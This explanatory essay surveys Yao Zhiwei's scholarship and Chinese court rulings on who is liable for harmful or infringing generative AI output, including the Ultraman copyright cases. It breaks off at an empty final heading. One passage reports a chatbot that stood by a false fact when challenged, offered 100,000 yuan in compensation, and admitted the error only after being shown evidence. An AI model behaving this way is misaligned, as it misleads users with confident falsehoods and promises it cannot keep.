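# Yao Zhiwei on who is liable for harmful or infringing generative AI output

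## Yao's account of platform liability before generative AI (2018)

Yao Zhiwei (姚志伟) is a Chinese legal scholar who studies internet companies' liability for the content on their services. In 2018 Yao was an associate professor of law at the Guangdong University of Finance, and has since become a professor at the law school of the Guangdong University of Finance and Economics, a separate institution. Yao's earlier work covers online advertising and platforms that host other people's posts. Yao turned to generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound in response to a user's prompt) in a 2023 article with Li Zhuolin on the risks of its content. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect the same year.

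Platforms and AI raise much the same practical problem. Online content harms someone, the person behind it is anonymous or has no money, and the injured party seeks compensation from the company whose system carried or produced it. For years before chatbots existed, Chinese courts had disagreed about when a platform should pay. In *公法阴影下的避风港* ("The safe harbour in the shadow of public law", 2018), Yao examined one reason the answer kept changing: regulators require platforms to check what users post, but the law governing private lawsuits does not.

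### Fault, safe harbours and two kinds of duty

A claim for compensation over harmful content is usually a claim in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongs between private parties. Under the ordinary Chinese rule, the injured person must show a harmful act, damage, a causal link between them, and fault. Fault means roughly that the defendant knew of the harm or took less care than the law expects. Lawyers call the expected precautions the duty of care, and failing to meet that duty is negligence.

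Someone who uploads a pirated film infringes copyright directly. Chinese tort law treats the video site as a network service provider, an intermediary that carries, stores or links to what others post. The site infringes only indirectly, by helping the uploader or by failing to stop the upload when it should. Asia IP's *Rules for determining civil liability of online platforms for IP infringement* lists what courts typically look for before they hold a platform liable in this way: a direct infringement by a user, a valid notice from the rights holder, a failure to act on it in time, and further damage. A platform can also be liable without any notice if it knew or should have known of the infringement, and much of Yao's argument depends on the words "should have known".

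A safe harbour is a rule that spares an intermediary from paying damages for other people's content if it meets set conditions, usually that it removes the content after a notice. The model is section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Yao explains that the rule exists because an intermediary faces far too much material to check item by item. For the same reason, the protection under section 512 does not depend on the intermediary monitoring its service or looking for infringements. Article 15 of the European Union's E-Commerce Directive adopted the same principle by barring member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. China brought the safe harbour into Article 36 of its Tort Liability Law, which the legislature passed in 2009, and extended it beyond copyright to other civil wrongs online. The Civil Code replaced that law in 2021, and the rules are now in Articles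 1195 to 1197. Asia IP points out that even when a platform loses the safe harbour, the claimant still has to prove the elements of the wrong.

All of this is private law, under which the platform owes a duty to the person harmed, who can enforce it by suing for damages. Under public law, the platform owes duties to the state, which a regulator enforces with fines, orders or closure. The same video can put a platform in breach of both, but the standards differ. Wang, in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, traces the public duty to a 2000 regulation that required all internet information services to monitor for illegal content and stop distributing any they found. Wang thinks it is misleading to call the Chinese system one of strict liability, as observers sometimes do, because the strictness applies only towards regulators, and only for some kinds of banned content. Towards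 users whose rights the content infringes, a Chinese platform has conditional liability, much like a European platform.

### The paradox

Before getting to the conflict, Yao separates two duties that Chinese writers often ran together. A duty to review requires the platform to go looking: to take active steps to check whether third-party content is illegal, and to stop what it finds. A duty of care requires no search, only that the platform act promptly where it can or should notice a violation. Yao's argument for keeping them apart is short. American and European law both lift the duty to review from intermediaries. If it were the same thing as the duty of care, those laws would have abolished the duty of care as well, and nobody believes that they did. (Yao is concerned throughout with general review of everything on a service. Chinese private law leaves room for narrower duties to check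 particular content in particular circumstances.)

In public law, Yao finds the duty to review in several forms. Some rules explicitly require checks, such as those that make online food marketplaces inspect the businesses and information on their sites. Others require platforms to set up an inspection and monitoring system. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law is vaguer and only requires network operators to strengthen their management of what users post. But the internet regulator's rules for forums and comment sections show that the regulator interprets "management" to include review.

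In private law, providers of technical services have no general duty to review, according to the legislature's commentary on Article 36. The Supreme People's Court has instructed judges not to find a platform at fault merely because it failed to check proactively for infringements of copyright owners' online rights. In 2011, the court also warned judges against imposing a general duty of prior review or a relatively high duty of care.

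Yao calls this a paradox, though strictly speaking it need not be one, since many legal systems punish conduct without letting private persons sue over it. The problem Yao identifies arises when a court applies the public duty in deciding a private claim, so that the safe harbour remains in law but no longer protects anyone.

### How the public duty reaches private lawsuits

The crudest way is to infer that because the platform owes the state a duty to review, it owes the injured person one too. In 2004 a user of a Sohu bulletin board for business opportunities posted an article that called the company Lantian Technology a gang of swindlers. Lantian sued Sohu but could not prove that it had sent Sohu a notice, so the case depended on whether Sohu should have checked the post unprompted. The Suzhou Intermediate People's Court held that it should have. The 2000 regulation prohibited nine categories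 of information, and in the court's view Sohu had to screen for them, by hand or by technical means, even when nobody complained.

The court referred to a prudent "duty of care", a term from tort law. Yao argues that this was in substance a duty to review, and that it came only from the regulation. The judges said this duty differed from the one in online copyright disputes, but Yao worries that nothing in their reasoning would prevent another court from applying it to those disputes.

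Breaching a public rule can also lead to civil liability in a less obvious way, by establishing fault. Many Chinese scholars accept that any statute, including one outside civil law, can be a source of the duty of care. On that view, a platform that breaches a public rule is careless by definition. Yao's example is *Gangyi v. Guxiang*, a 2008 trademark dispute over keyword advertising. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court classed the keyword service as advertising and cited Article 27 of the Advertising Law, which required advertising businesses to verify the content of advertisements. Guxiang had not done so, and the court held it civilly liable. The court did not explain in any detail how a failure to verify advertisements amounts to trademark infringement. Yao's reconstruction, which is a natural one, is that breaching the public rule shows a lack of reasonable care, and that this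 establishes fault.

So a platform may have to pay damages if it skips the review, and Yao next shows that it may have to pay them even if it carries out the review.

The safe harbour assumes that an intermediary has no real contact with the content. Courts expect more care from a platform that does, for instance by selecting, editing or recommending videos, or by putting a popular film on its home page. Chinese rules on online video require sites to employ reviewers and check programmes against a list of ten banned categories, mostly political, pornographic or violent. In *Xinchuan v. Tudou* (2008), the rights holder of the comedy *Crazy Stone* sued the video-sharing site Tudou, where users had uploaded the film. Tudou's staff had reviewed the uploads for banned material. The Shanghai High People's Court reasoned that because the film was a hit at the time, the reviewers must have recognised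 it, and Tudou therefore should have known of the infringement.

The Tudou ruling is hard to fault on its own facts. People who screen videos for a living would recognise a current hit and know that its producers had not given it away on a sharing site. But if courts apply the reasoning generally, every platform with a public duty to review has some contact with everything users upload, and so is always close to "should have known". Reviewing uploads to avoid punishment by the regulator then exposes the platform to lawsuits from copyright owners.

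All three cases date from before Article 36 took effect in 2010, and before the Supreme People's Court's provisions on online copyright, in force from 2013, which contain the instruction about proactive checks. The cases therefore leave open whether the legislature and the court had already dealt with the problem by 2018. Xiao (2023), in *Making the Private Public*, is the best evidence that they had not. Xiao describes the same split under the Civil Code and the same dilemma for platforms, citing the Suzhou and Guangzhou judgments, and adds two Beijing cases from 2019 and 2021 as examples of rulings in which proactive measures against illegal content put a platform's safe harbour at risk. Two cases do not show how often this happens, but they do show that courts still used this reasoning after the reforms.

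### The firewall

Yao argues that Chinese tort law does not limit which public rules judges can rely on. In contract law, a contract is void if it violates a mandatory provision of a statute or an administrative regulation, and this wording excludes the lesser rules that ministries issue. Scholars call such a provision a referral clause because it refers the civil judge to public law on stated terms. Tort law has no referral clause, so judges tend to treat the breach of any public rule as carelessness.

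Yao's proposed "firewall" has two parts. First, judges should stop inferring a private duty to review from a public one. Second, when a claimant argues that breach of a public rule proves fault, the court should accept this only if the rule is a "protective norm", an idea Yao takes from Article 184 of Taiwan's Civil Code. A rule qualifies only if it describes the required conduct clearly enough, the victim belongs to the group it is meant to protect, and the injury is of the kind it is meant to prevent. Yao suggests that the Supreme People's Court introduce this test for online torts by judicial interpretation, and that judges apply it within their discretion until then.

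Under this test, Guxiang's breach of Article 27 of the Advertising Law should not have counted in the trademark claim in the keyword case. Article 27 does impose a specific duty, but its requirements to verify content and refuse untrue advertisements are aimed at false advertising. The law's opening article also names consumers as the people it protects, and a trademark owner is not a consumer misled by an advertisement.

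Yao does not apply the test to the Sohu case, where the result fits Yao's argument much less well. The ten banned categories for online video, which Yao quotes, include content that insults or defames others or infringes their lawful rights, and the 2000 regulation has a matching item among its nine. A company defamed by a post looks very much like a person whom these items protect. If so, the firewall would let through the claim that Yao uses as the leading example of what goes wrong. The difficulty is not limited to this case because, as Xiao observes, the public duty to monitor covers content that violates private rights as well as content that offends the state. Yao could reply that a list of forbidden content does not describe a duty of conduct clearly enough, or that the private-law exemption from review should prevail whatever the regulation protects, but does not say which.

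A firewall would plainly leave some victims worse off. Lantian, for example, had no proof of notice. If the public duty were excluded from the case, Lantian would have to show that Sohu knew or should have known about one post among a great many, and it would probably fail. It could still send a notice and have the post removed, but it would get nothing from Sohu for the harm done before then, since any fine Sohu paid would go to a regulator.

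Yao does not address the objection directly. The article focuses on the burden on platforms and on an internet industry that Yao regards as dependent on the safe harbour, but its materials suggest an answer. The firewall blocks only the duty to review, so a platform that ignores a notice or an obvious violation is still liable. Victims could also still rely on a public rule that was meant to protect them. For example, someone who fell ill from food bought through an online marketplace would have a good argument that the inspection rules existed for their benefit. Victims would lose only if their claims depended on a rule made for somebody else or for the public at large. Whether that is fair depends on how far one thinks platforms should act as insurers for anonymous users, and Yao implies that they should not.

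### The exemption

A firewall would not help Tudou, because its problem came from obeying the public rule. For this Yao proposes an exemption, again by judicial interpretation and later perhaps in the Copyright Law. A court could not treat review under a public duty as substantive contact with the content, and could not use that review to raise the platform's duty of care or to find that it "should have known".

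Yao cites American sources in support. The House of Representatives' report on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act stated that courts should not withdraw the safe harbour because a provider had checked content to prevent infringement. A federal court in California took a similar line in *Hendrickson v. eBay* in 2001. Yao argues that it should make no difference whether the review is voluntary or compulsory.

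The analogy is weaker than it appears, because American lawmakers were protecting voluntary checks against infringement, which a provider might abandon if checking exposed it to lawsuits. A Chinese platform must review content whatever the courts decide, so there is no such incentive to preserve, and its review mostly looks for something other than piracy. The analogy still supports the argument that it is unfair for the state to compel a company to review content and then let others sue it for having seen infringing material.

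The exemption would disadvantage copyright owners. A site's reviewers could watch an entire pirated hit and pass it as free of pornography and politics, and the site could still deny that it should have known about the infringement. Yao's wording deals only with what a platform should have known, so an owner seems still to have a claim if they can prove that a reviewer actually recognised the film, though such proof would be hard to get from outside the company. Yao also mentions that a platform may face a claim from a user if it misjudges its public duty and blocks that user's lawful content, but the suggested clause does not cover this part of the dilemma.

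Yao concluded by conceding that the law might change. By 2018 the European Commission had proposed that certain platforms work with copyright holders and use content-recognition technology against piracy, and some Chinese scholars wanted a filtering duty in copyright law as well. Either change would bring a duty to review into private law, and a firewall built to keep that duty out would need rethinking. Yao suggested making the public duty technical too, so that platforms would discharge it with automated recognition tools and the two duties could match again. This would also weaken the reasoning in the Tudou case, since a filter that searches for known pornographic images does not recognise a hit comedy as a human reviewer would. Yao did not develop the idea further, and treated it as outside the law then in force.

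## The 2023 rules and Yao and Li's proposal for AI content

Yao's 2018 remedies assumed that someone other than the platform had made the harmful content. But nobody uploads a chatbot's answer. A user types a question, the model generates a reply, and the company running the service may never look at either. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following spring Chinese regulators had proposed treating the company as the producer of the reply and holding it responsible.

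### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for comment on 11 April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. On 13 July the regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), Kawashima (2025) argues that the draft was extremely control-minded and that the July text turned abruptly towards innovation.

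The lawyer Cai Peng (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the two versions side by side. These are the changes that matter most for liability:

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; research and in-house use fall outside |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
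| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth and accuracy | Providers must take effective measures to improve both |
| Output that breaks the rules | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, and correct the model; no deadline |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Include fines and termination of the service | Go no further than suspension of the service |
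| Responsibility for content | Provider is responsible as producer of what its product generates | Provider is responsible, "in accordance with law", as a producer of online content |

No provider could have met the draft's demand for accuracy, because a language model composes text from statistical patterns in its training data and can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Providers can at least meet a duty to take effective measures, although there is plenty of room to argue afterwards about whether the measures were good enough.

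The narrower scope helped companies still developing a model and those that only wanted AI tools for their own staff, according to Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"). The penalties changed less than they appear to have, because regulators can still fine a provider under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. The gentler approach of asking for correction first applies where existing laws and regulations have no express provision, as PwC China (2023) explains in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*.

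The clause on responsibility for content changed least, which fits the purpose of the rules. In an official Q&A on the Measures, the regulators listed false information first among the problems the technology had caused, ahead of harm to personal information, data security and bias. Zou, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, also identifies content safety and security as a particular concern of the Measures.

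### Articles 9 and 14

Under Article 9 of the Interim Measures, providers must "bear the responsibility of online information content producers" in accordance with law and fulfil their online information security duties. If the content involves personal information, they also take on the legal duties of a company that handles it. They must sign an agreement with registered users setting out each side's rights and duties.

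Chinese internet regulation already used the term "content producer". Rules the same regulator issued in 2019 define a producer as anyone who makes, copies or publishes online content, and they give producers and platforms separate duties. For example, a blogger is a producer, and the site that hosts the blog is a platform.

The rest of the Measures does not fit well with this. Article 2 describes the regulated activity as a service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer that service, including through a programming interface. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Copyright liability of generative AI platforms"), objects that China's rules never clearly separate supplying content from supplying a service. It is therefore unclear which law governs a provider and on what ground a court should hold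 it liable. A company that supplies content is liable for its own act and cannot rely on the notice rules that protect a network service provider.

Article 14 gives the provider duties more like a platform's. In the English translation hosted by CYRILLA, a provider that discovers illegal content must respond promptly, including by "stopping its generation or transmission and removal". It must also correct the problem through "measures such as model optimization training" and report to the authorities. If it discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their service, and it must also keep records and report the activity.

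Much of this repeats Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law as it stood in 2023, which required network operators to stop transmitting banned material posted by users, remove it, keep records and report it. The new duties for AI are to stop generating the material and to correct the model. The word "discover" suits a company that learns about content after it appears, unlike a newspaper, which normally knows what is in its own articles.

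The two articles are compatible if Article 9 covers only a provider's duties to the state. The Measures provide for administrative penalties and criminal liability, not damages, and the words "in accordance with law" suggest that a producer is responsible only to the extent that other laws provide. But the text does not stop a judge from using Article 9 in a private lawsuit. Article 9 is a rule made by government departments and ranks below a statute, and Yao had complained in 2018 that tort law does not limit which rules of this kind can prove fault.

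### What Yao and Li set out to cover

Yao and Li Zhuolin published *生成式人工智能内容风险的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the content risks of generative AI") in the fifth 2023 issue of the *Journal of Xi'an Jiaotong University (Social Sciences)*. Both worked at the Institute for Rule of Law and Economic Development of the Guangdong University of Finance and Economics. The article's catalogue record has no abstract. Its keywords include content risks, information disclosure, content responsibility and safe harbour, but they do not show which risks Yao and Li meant, whom they would hold responsible, or whether they supported a safe harbour for providers and, if so, on what conditions.

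The Measures already require several kinds of disclosure. Providers must tell the public which users, occasions and purposes a service is meant for. They must label generated images and videos, and publish how they handle complaints and how long a reply will take. When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. An injured person could not learn from these disclosures why a model had produced a particular falsehood, or whether the provider had seen the same falsehood before.

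Article 9 of the Measures covers responsibility for content. The Measures have no safe harbour clause that spares a provider from damages if it acts promptly on a notice. In 2023, a scholar who wanted one had to argue for extending the Civil Code's rules for network service providers to AI, or for new law.

Yao's position on AI search is clearer. Cheng Xiao (2026), in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* ("Tort liability of generative AI for harm to reputation"), reports that in 2025 Yao declined to class AI search providers as mere technical intermediaries, because their models write the answer. That article is later and covers only one type of service, so it doesn't reliably show what Yao thought in 2023.

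### A false criminal record

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant by name, and it falsely replies that the applicant has a conviction for fraud. The chatbot belongs to a small firm that built it on another company's model through a programming interface. The employer then forwards the answer to a colleague.

Cheng describes a similar real case, in which ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, an American talk-show host. A Georgia state court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not proved fault.

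Under the Chinese Measures, the small firm is a provider because it offers the service to the public. The model developer appears to be one too, since Article 22 covers services supplied through a programming interface. Once either discovers the false answer, Article 14 requires it to stop and remove the answer, correct the problem and report it. The firm can block the applicant's name in its own app, but usually only the developer can retrain the underlying model. The Measures do not divide the work or the blame between them. The employer also has duties, because Article 4 forbids both users and providers to infringe other people's right to reputation.

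To get damages, the applicant has to rely on private law. Harm to reputation requires that a third person learn of the false statement. If the applicant had asked the question and been the only one to see the reply, Cheng would find no publication and so no claim. But here the employer read it, which is enough because the number of readers does not matter at this stage.

The applicant must also have suffered harm, which depends on whether readers believe the chatbot. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* ("Damages for torts by generative AI service providers"), accepts that a warning in the chat window weakens the case, because it gives users a reason to doubt the answer. But people will rely on AI more and more, so Xu would treat the false output as initial evidence of harm and make the provider disprove it. That seems right for the applicant, who cannot know what the employer believed.

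Fault is the hardest element to prove. Cheng regards the output as the provider's own act and would not let the provider use the notice rules as a defence, but would still require fault. A breach of a legal duty counts as negligence. If the provider has breached none, the court looks at the circumstances and at what the technology could do at the time. When a model generates a false answer, Xu sees negligence at most, not intent, because the provider can foresee that its model will produce some falsehoods but not which ones. Xu adds that the provider is often not at fault at all before it receives a notice. The producer label in Article 9 therefore does not settle liability. Even if a judge agreed with Cheng that the provider had in effect made the statement itself, the applicant could easily get nothing for the first false answer.

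Yao's firewall was meant to settle which legal duties count. It admits only rules that prescribe clear conduct and protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. Article 9 would probably fail, because "the responsibility of a content producer" does not specify any conduct. Article 4 expressly protects reputation, but it also prescribes little specific conduct. The rules on training data and labelling are more specific, and Xu classes them as protective norms. The applicant would still have to show that bad data or careless labelling led to this particular sentence, which looks nearly impossible from outside the company. Article 14 fits best because it sets out definite steps and clearly protects a person whom the output defames, but it applies only after the provider has discovered the problem.

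Applied to AI, the firewall would therefore leave the applicant in much the same position as Lantian Technology, the company in the Sohu case that could not prove notice. The applicant would be worse off in one respect, because Lantian could in principle have sued the person who wrote the post, whereas here the employer only asked a question. Cheng reports that American opponents of immunity for AI companies make the same point. They argue that the older immunity cases left an actual speaker to sue, at least in theory, while immunity for AI output would leave nobody. This is a serious reason not to apply the 2018 scheme to chatbots unchanged.

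Yao's proposed exemption for compulsory review would make little difference. Separate Chinese rules on synthetic content require providers to check user inputs and system outputs, by machine or by hand. Under the exemption, a court could not infer from those checks that the provider should have known the conviction was false. A court would rarely have reason to do so anyway, because a filter for pornography or banned political content cannot detect a false statement about a private person. The provider also comes into contact with the content by generating it, which the exemption was not designed to excuse.

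The applicant's position improves after a complaint. If the provider ignores a valid notice, Xu would allow a finding of intentional fault and would add the cost of further notices to the damages, though normally not the cost of the first. The provider does not have to guarantee that the falsehood will never return. If the provider has blocked only some of the prompts that produce the falsehood, the court should consider how well the block works. If the falsehood is likely to return and hard to prevent, Xu would let the court award compensation for the repeat in advance.

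Xu would not make the provider pay for the harm that the employer caused by forwarding the answer, because under the Civil Code a third party who causes damage is liable for it. The applicant might not recover compensation from the employer either, because someone who believed the answer and showed it to one colleague may not have been careless.

The applicant probably wants a correction most. Xu suggests that the provider send one to every user who received the false answer, which its stored conversations may make possible, or post it on a public page if privacy rules or cost prevent this. Xu expects damages to be modest and seldom to cover mental distress, and thinks a forced apology is unsuitable where the provider was merely negligent.

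Xu admits that sums like these give providers little reason to prevent the next false answer. Their models may slightly harm many people, few of whom will sue, so Xu relies on administrative penalties to deter providers. Yao's firewall also needs an active regulator, because it leaves nobody else to enforce the public duty.

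## Court rulings on AI providers and Yao's reading of the first one (2024 to 2026)

On 8 February 2024, less than six months after the Interim Measures took effect, the Guangzhou Internet Court used them to decide a private lawsuit. It ordered a company to pay damages because its website had generated pictures of Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese series. This was China's first judgment on copyright infringement by AI output, and Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes it as the first in the world.

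### The Guangzhou Ultraman judgment

Tse (2024) reports in *Generative artificial intelligence services infringed rights of reproduction and adaptation* that the Japanese company Tsuburaya Productions owns the copyright in Ultraman and had registered pictures of the character in China. Tsuburaya had given SCLA, a Shanghai licensing company, exclusive rights in China, including the right to sue. SCLA typed requests such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna" into a website with a chatbot and an image generator, and got pictures that looked like the character. SCLA sued the site's operator, who is not named in the published judgment, for 300,000 yuan. The court ruled in just over a month.

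The operator had connected its site to another firm's image-generation model through a programming interface, which made it a deployer rather than the developer. It argued that it had outsourced the drawing service, but the court rejected that defence. SCLA had not sued the model developer, and the court did not clarify the developer's liability.

The judges compared the generated pictures with the originals and found that the company had infringed two rights. Some pictures substantially copied Ultraman's original features, which infringed the right of reproduction. Others kept part of the original and added new features, which infringed the right of adaptation. SCLA also relied on its right to make the work available online, but the court did not rule on it because it thought the first two rights already covered the conduct.

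When the court found reproduction, it noted that the defendant had probably come across a character as famous as Ultraman. That is an odd inference about a company that did not train the model. The useful question was whether the training data contained Ultraman, but the party best placed to answer it was not in court.

Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, object that the court did not first decide whether the generated pictures could be copyright works. This matters mostly for adaptation, because an adaptation is a new original work, and a picture without a human author may not be one. The Beijing Internet Court had already recognised an AI-generated image as a copyright work in November 2023 (Linklaters, *China*, 2024). But deciding the question would have done little to help the defendant, since a picture that is not an adaptation can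 still be a copy.

SCLA won much less than it had asked for. The court ordered the company to install keyword filters or similar measures to stop the site from producing pictures substantially similar to Ultraman. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not done any training. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 dollars), including SCLA's expenses. In setting the sum, the judges considered Ultraman's fame, the company's efforts to prevent further infringement and the limited impact. They also said the law should not burden service providers with excessive obligations.

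Xu suggests that even this small sum may have been partly punitive, if the site had generated only a few Ultraman pictures. The usual ways of calculating copyright damages work badly here because nobody can tell how many sales the owner lost to an image generator, one character accounts for a tiny share of a provider's income, and there is no settled market price for licensing a character for use in a model. Courts therefore mostly have to rely on statutory damages, choosing a figure within a range set by law.

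The order to filter may matter more to providers than the money. A deployer can block the word "Ultraman" without changing the model. Xiong doubts that blocking is enough, because users can find wording that avoids the block. Where a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, Xiong would also require changes to the model. But a deployer usually cannot make those changes, and the Guangzhou order bound only the deployer.

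### The missing precautions

The court compared pictures to decide whether the company had infringed. For damages, it considered how careful the company had been. Chinese courts can order an infringer to stop without finding fault, but they normally must find fault to award compensation.

The judges found fault in three omissions, which Linklaters matches to articles of the Interim Measures. The company had no complaint channel for rights holders (Article 15). Its terms did not warn users to respect other people's intellectual property (Article 4). It did not prominently label its output as AI-generated (Article 12).

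These measures probably would not have prevented the pictures in the case. SCLA typed the prompts itself and already knew that Ultraman belonged to someone, so it did not need a warning. A label would not have changed the drawing. A complaint channel would have been of some use, because SCLA could have asked for a block before suing, but it could only have stopped pictures generated after the complaint.

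In 2018, Yao criticised treating a breach of a public rule as fault in a private claim. Xiong cites Yao's article on this point when asking whether a regulator's rules can serve directly as a basis for copyright liability. Xiong concludes that they cannot, because the Measures rest on public-law statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and exist to protect national security and the public interest.

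Yao also appears to have written about the Guangzhou judgment in a 2024 article titled, in translation, "Determining and preventing copyright infringement by AI-generated material", in the journal *地方立法研究*. The article's title, issue and argument are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether Yao accepts the finding of direct infringement, what Yao thinks of the three omissions, or which duties of care Yao would set instead.

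The 2018 firewall, with its test of clear conduct, protected group and type of injury, can still be applied to the judgment, though Yao's view may have changed since. Article 15 fits the test best, since it specifies what providers must set up, and copyright owners are among the people most likely to need it. Article 4 explicitly protects intellectual property, but it is a general instruction to respect other people's rights, and the specific duty to put a warning in the terms of use depends on how the court read it. Article 12 fits worst. Linklaters says its purpose is to prevent confusion, and it most obviously protects people who might mistake a generated picture for a real one. A label might also help an owner trace a copy to its source, but that seems a side benefit.

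Yao's test would probably remove one of the three grounds and weaken another. A critic of the firewall could reasonably doubt that this would have changed the result. Without relying on any public rule, a court could call it careless to let a commercial image generator draw a famous character requested by name when a simple filter might have stopped it. Wu Nan (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* ("A study of copyright infringement by generative AI"), takes up a related question for Japan, which has no counterpart to the Interim Measures, and argues that a provider who neglects its duty of care can reasonably be held liable there as well.

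### The Hangzhou Ultraman case

SCLA next sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, whose platform let users upload pictures, train a model on them and generate new images. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* dates the filing to 20 February 2024, twelve days after the Guangzhou judgment. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in September 2024, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on 30 December.

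SCLA won again, but on a different legal theory. As Xiong reports, the Hangzhou court held that a platform has no automatic duty to check in advance users' prompts or what they do with the results. It is liable for helping users infringe only if it is at fault over a specific infringement. The court described the platform as a new type of network service. Xiong comments that the label changed nothing, because the judges applied the same tests they already used for sites hosting other people's uploads.

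The platform failed those tests. Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices* attributes the platform's liability to the lack of an effective system for handling complaints. The court also considered Ultraman's fame and how visibly the platform displayed the Ultraman material. It set compensation at 30,000 yuan.

This reasoning resembles the 2008 Tudou judgment, which also relied on a work's fame. Yao's proposed exemption would not have helped the Hangzhou platform, because it covers only review that the state requires, and no one required the platform to display Ultraman prominently.

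Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the facts. In Hangzhou, users supplied the Ultraman pictures and trained models on them, so there was a human infringer for the platform to help, as when someone uploads a film. In Guangzhou, the model generated the picture from a few words typed by the user. That user was also acting for the rights holder, which cannot infringe its own copyright. To win on the Hangzhou theory, SCLA would have had to show that other users of the site had generated Ultraman.

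The facts do not fully explain the different rulings, because some lawyers would apply the Hangzhou approach to both companies. Xiong argues that a generative AI platform responds to a user, who decides what to ask for and whether to publish the result. The platform does not offer a particular picture on its own initiative or store it on a server beforehand. A deployer running someone else's model is even further removed, since it takes no part in generation at any stage. On this view, the Guangzhou court was wrong to treat the company as if it had supplied the content.

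This argument seems less persuasive for a prompt like SCLA's than for a user who uploads fifty stills of the character, and copyright law gives some support for that view. Copyright protects the way a work expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Someone who types "Ultraman Dyna" contributes only a name, while the colours, mask and proportions all come from the system that the company has chosen to offer. The user is therefore unlikely to be the one who made the copy, though this does not prove that the deployer made it rather than the developer.

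In practice, the two theories differ less than they seem to. Under the Guangzhou approach, a provider that had taken every precaution might escape damages but would still have to stop generating the pictures. Under the Hangzhou approach, the same provider would not have infringed, though it would have to act once it received a valid complaint. The larger difference is in what a claimant has to prove at the start. Both approaches require proof that the output resembles the work, but the Hangzhou approach also requires proof that the platform was careless about what its users did. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, group both cases with a Shanghai judgment under the question of whether the safe harbour for network service providers extends to AI platforms.

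### A wrong answer about a university

The Hangzhou Internet Court later heard a case about a chatbot's factual error. The *Zhejiang Legal Daily* (2026) reports that a user named Liang signed up in March 2025 for a general-purpose chatbot that a technology company ran on its own language model. On 29 June, Liang asked about applying to a university, and the reply contained false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the content proved wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and recommended suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

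Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The company argued that a model's output was not a statement of the company's intentions, that the company had taken proper care, and that Liang had lost nothing.

A claimant like Liang would do best under product liability, where the producer of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the claimant cannot prove fault. But the court held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and applied the ordinary fault rule. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single use and no workable quality standard, that wrong information is not usually dangerous in itself, and that providers cannot fully foresee or control what their models generate. It also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry.

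The argument about foresight is weak on its own, because product liability makes a bottling company pay for a burst bottle even though it cannot foresee which one will burst. The lack of a quality standard is a better reason. A product is defective only if it falls short of what people are entitled to expect, and nobody has settled how often a general chatbot is allowed to be wrong.

On fault, the court held that a provider has a strict duty to review output for material that the law bans, but need not guarantee that every ordinary statement is true. For ordinary statements, it must clearly warn users about the service's limits and use the reliability techniques common in the industry. This company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval, in which the system looks up outside material before composing an answer. The court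 found these measures sufficient and ruled against Liang, who had also not proved any actual loss.

This standard is consistent with the Interim Measures, which also do not require accuracy. The strict duty over banned content did not affect the outcome, because a non-existent campus is not banned content. However, a later court could use that duty to bring the duty to review into private lawsuits, where Yao did not want it.

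Liang's defeat is also weak evidence of how courts would treat claims by people who never used the chatbot. Liang was able to check the answer and did, but the job applicant with the invented fraud conviction cannot, because it is the employer who sees the answer and any warning beside it. A court could reasonably expect more of a provider in that case, even without strict liability.

The offer of 100,000 yuan was not binding under contract law. A promise binds a company only if it expresses the company's intention to be bound. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality, so it can neither make a promise itself nor act as the company's messenger, agent or representative in making one. The company also had not used the model to set or communicate terms, or indicated that it would stand by whatever the model generated. Liang had no good reason, judging by ordinary experience,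 to rely on an offer that turned up at random in a conversation about university admissions. A shop that sets up a chatbot to quote prices or approve refunds would find it much harder to use these last arguments, because its customers have good reason to think the shop means what the chatbot says.

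## How Chinese scholars divide liability, and where Yao stands among them

The Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts disagreed over whether an AI company makes an infringing picture itself or helps a user make it. Chinese scholars are also divided on this question, and two who give opposite answers both cite Yao.

### What other scholars take from Yao

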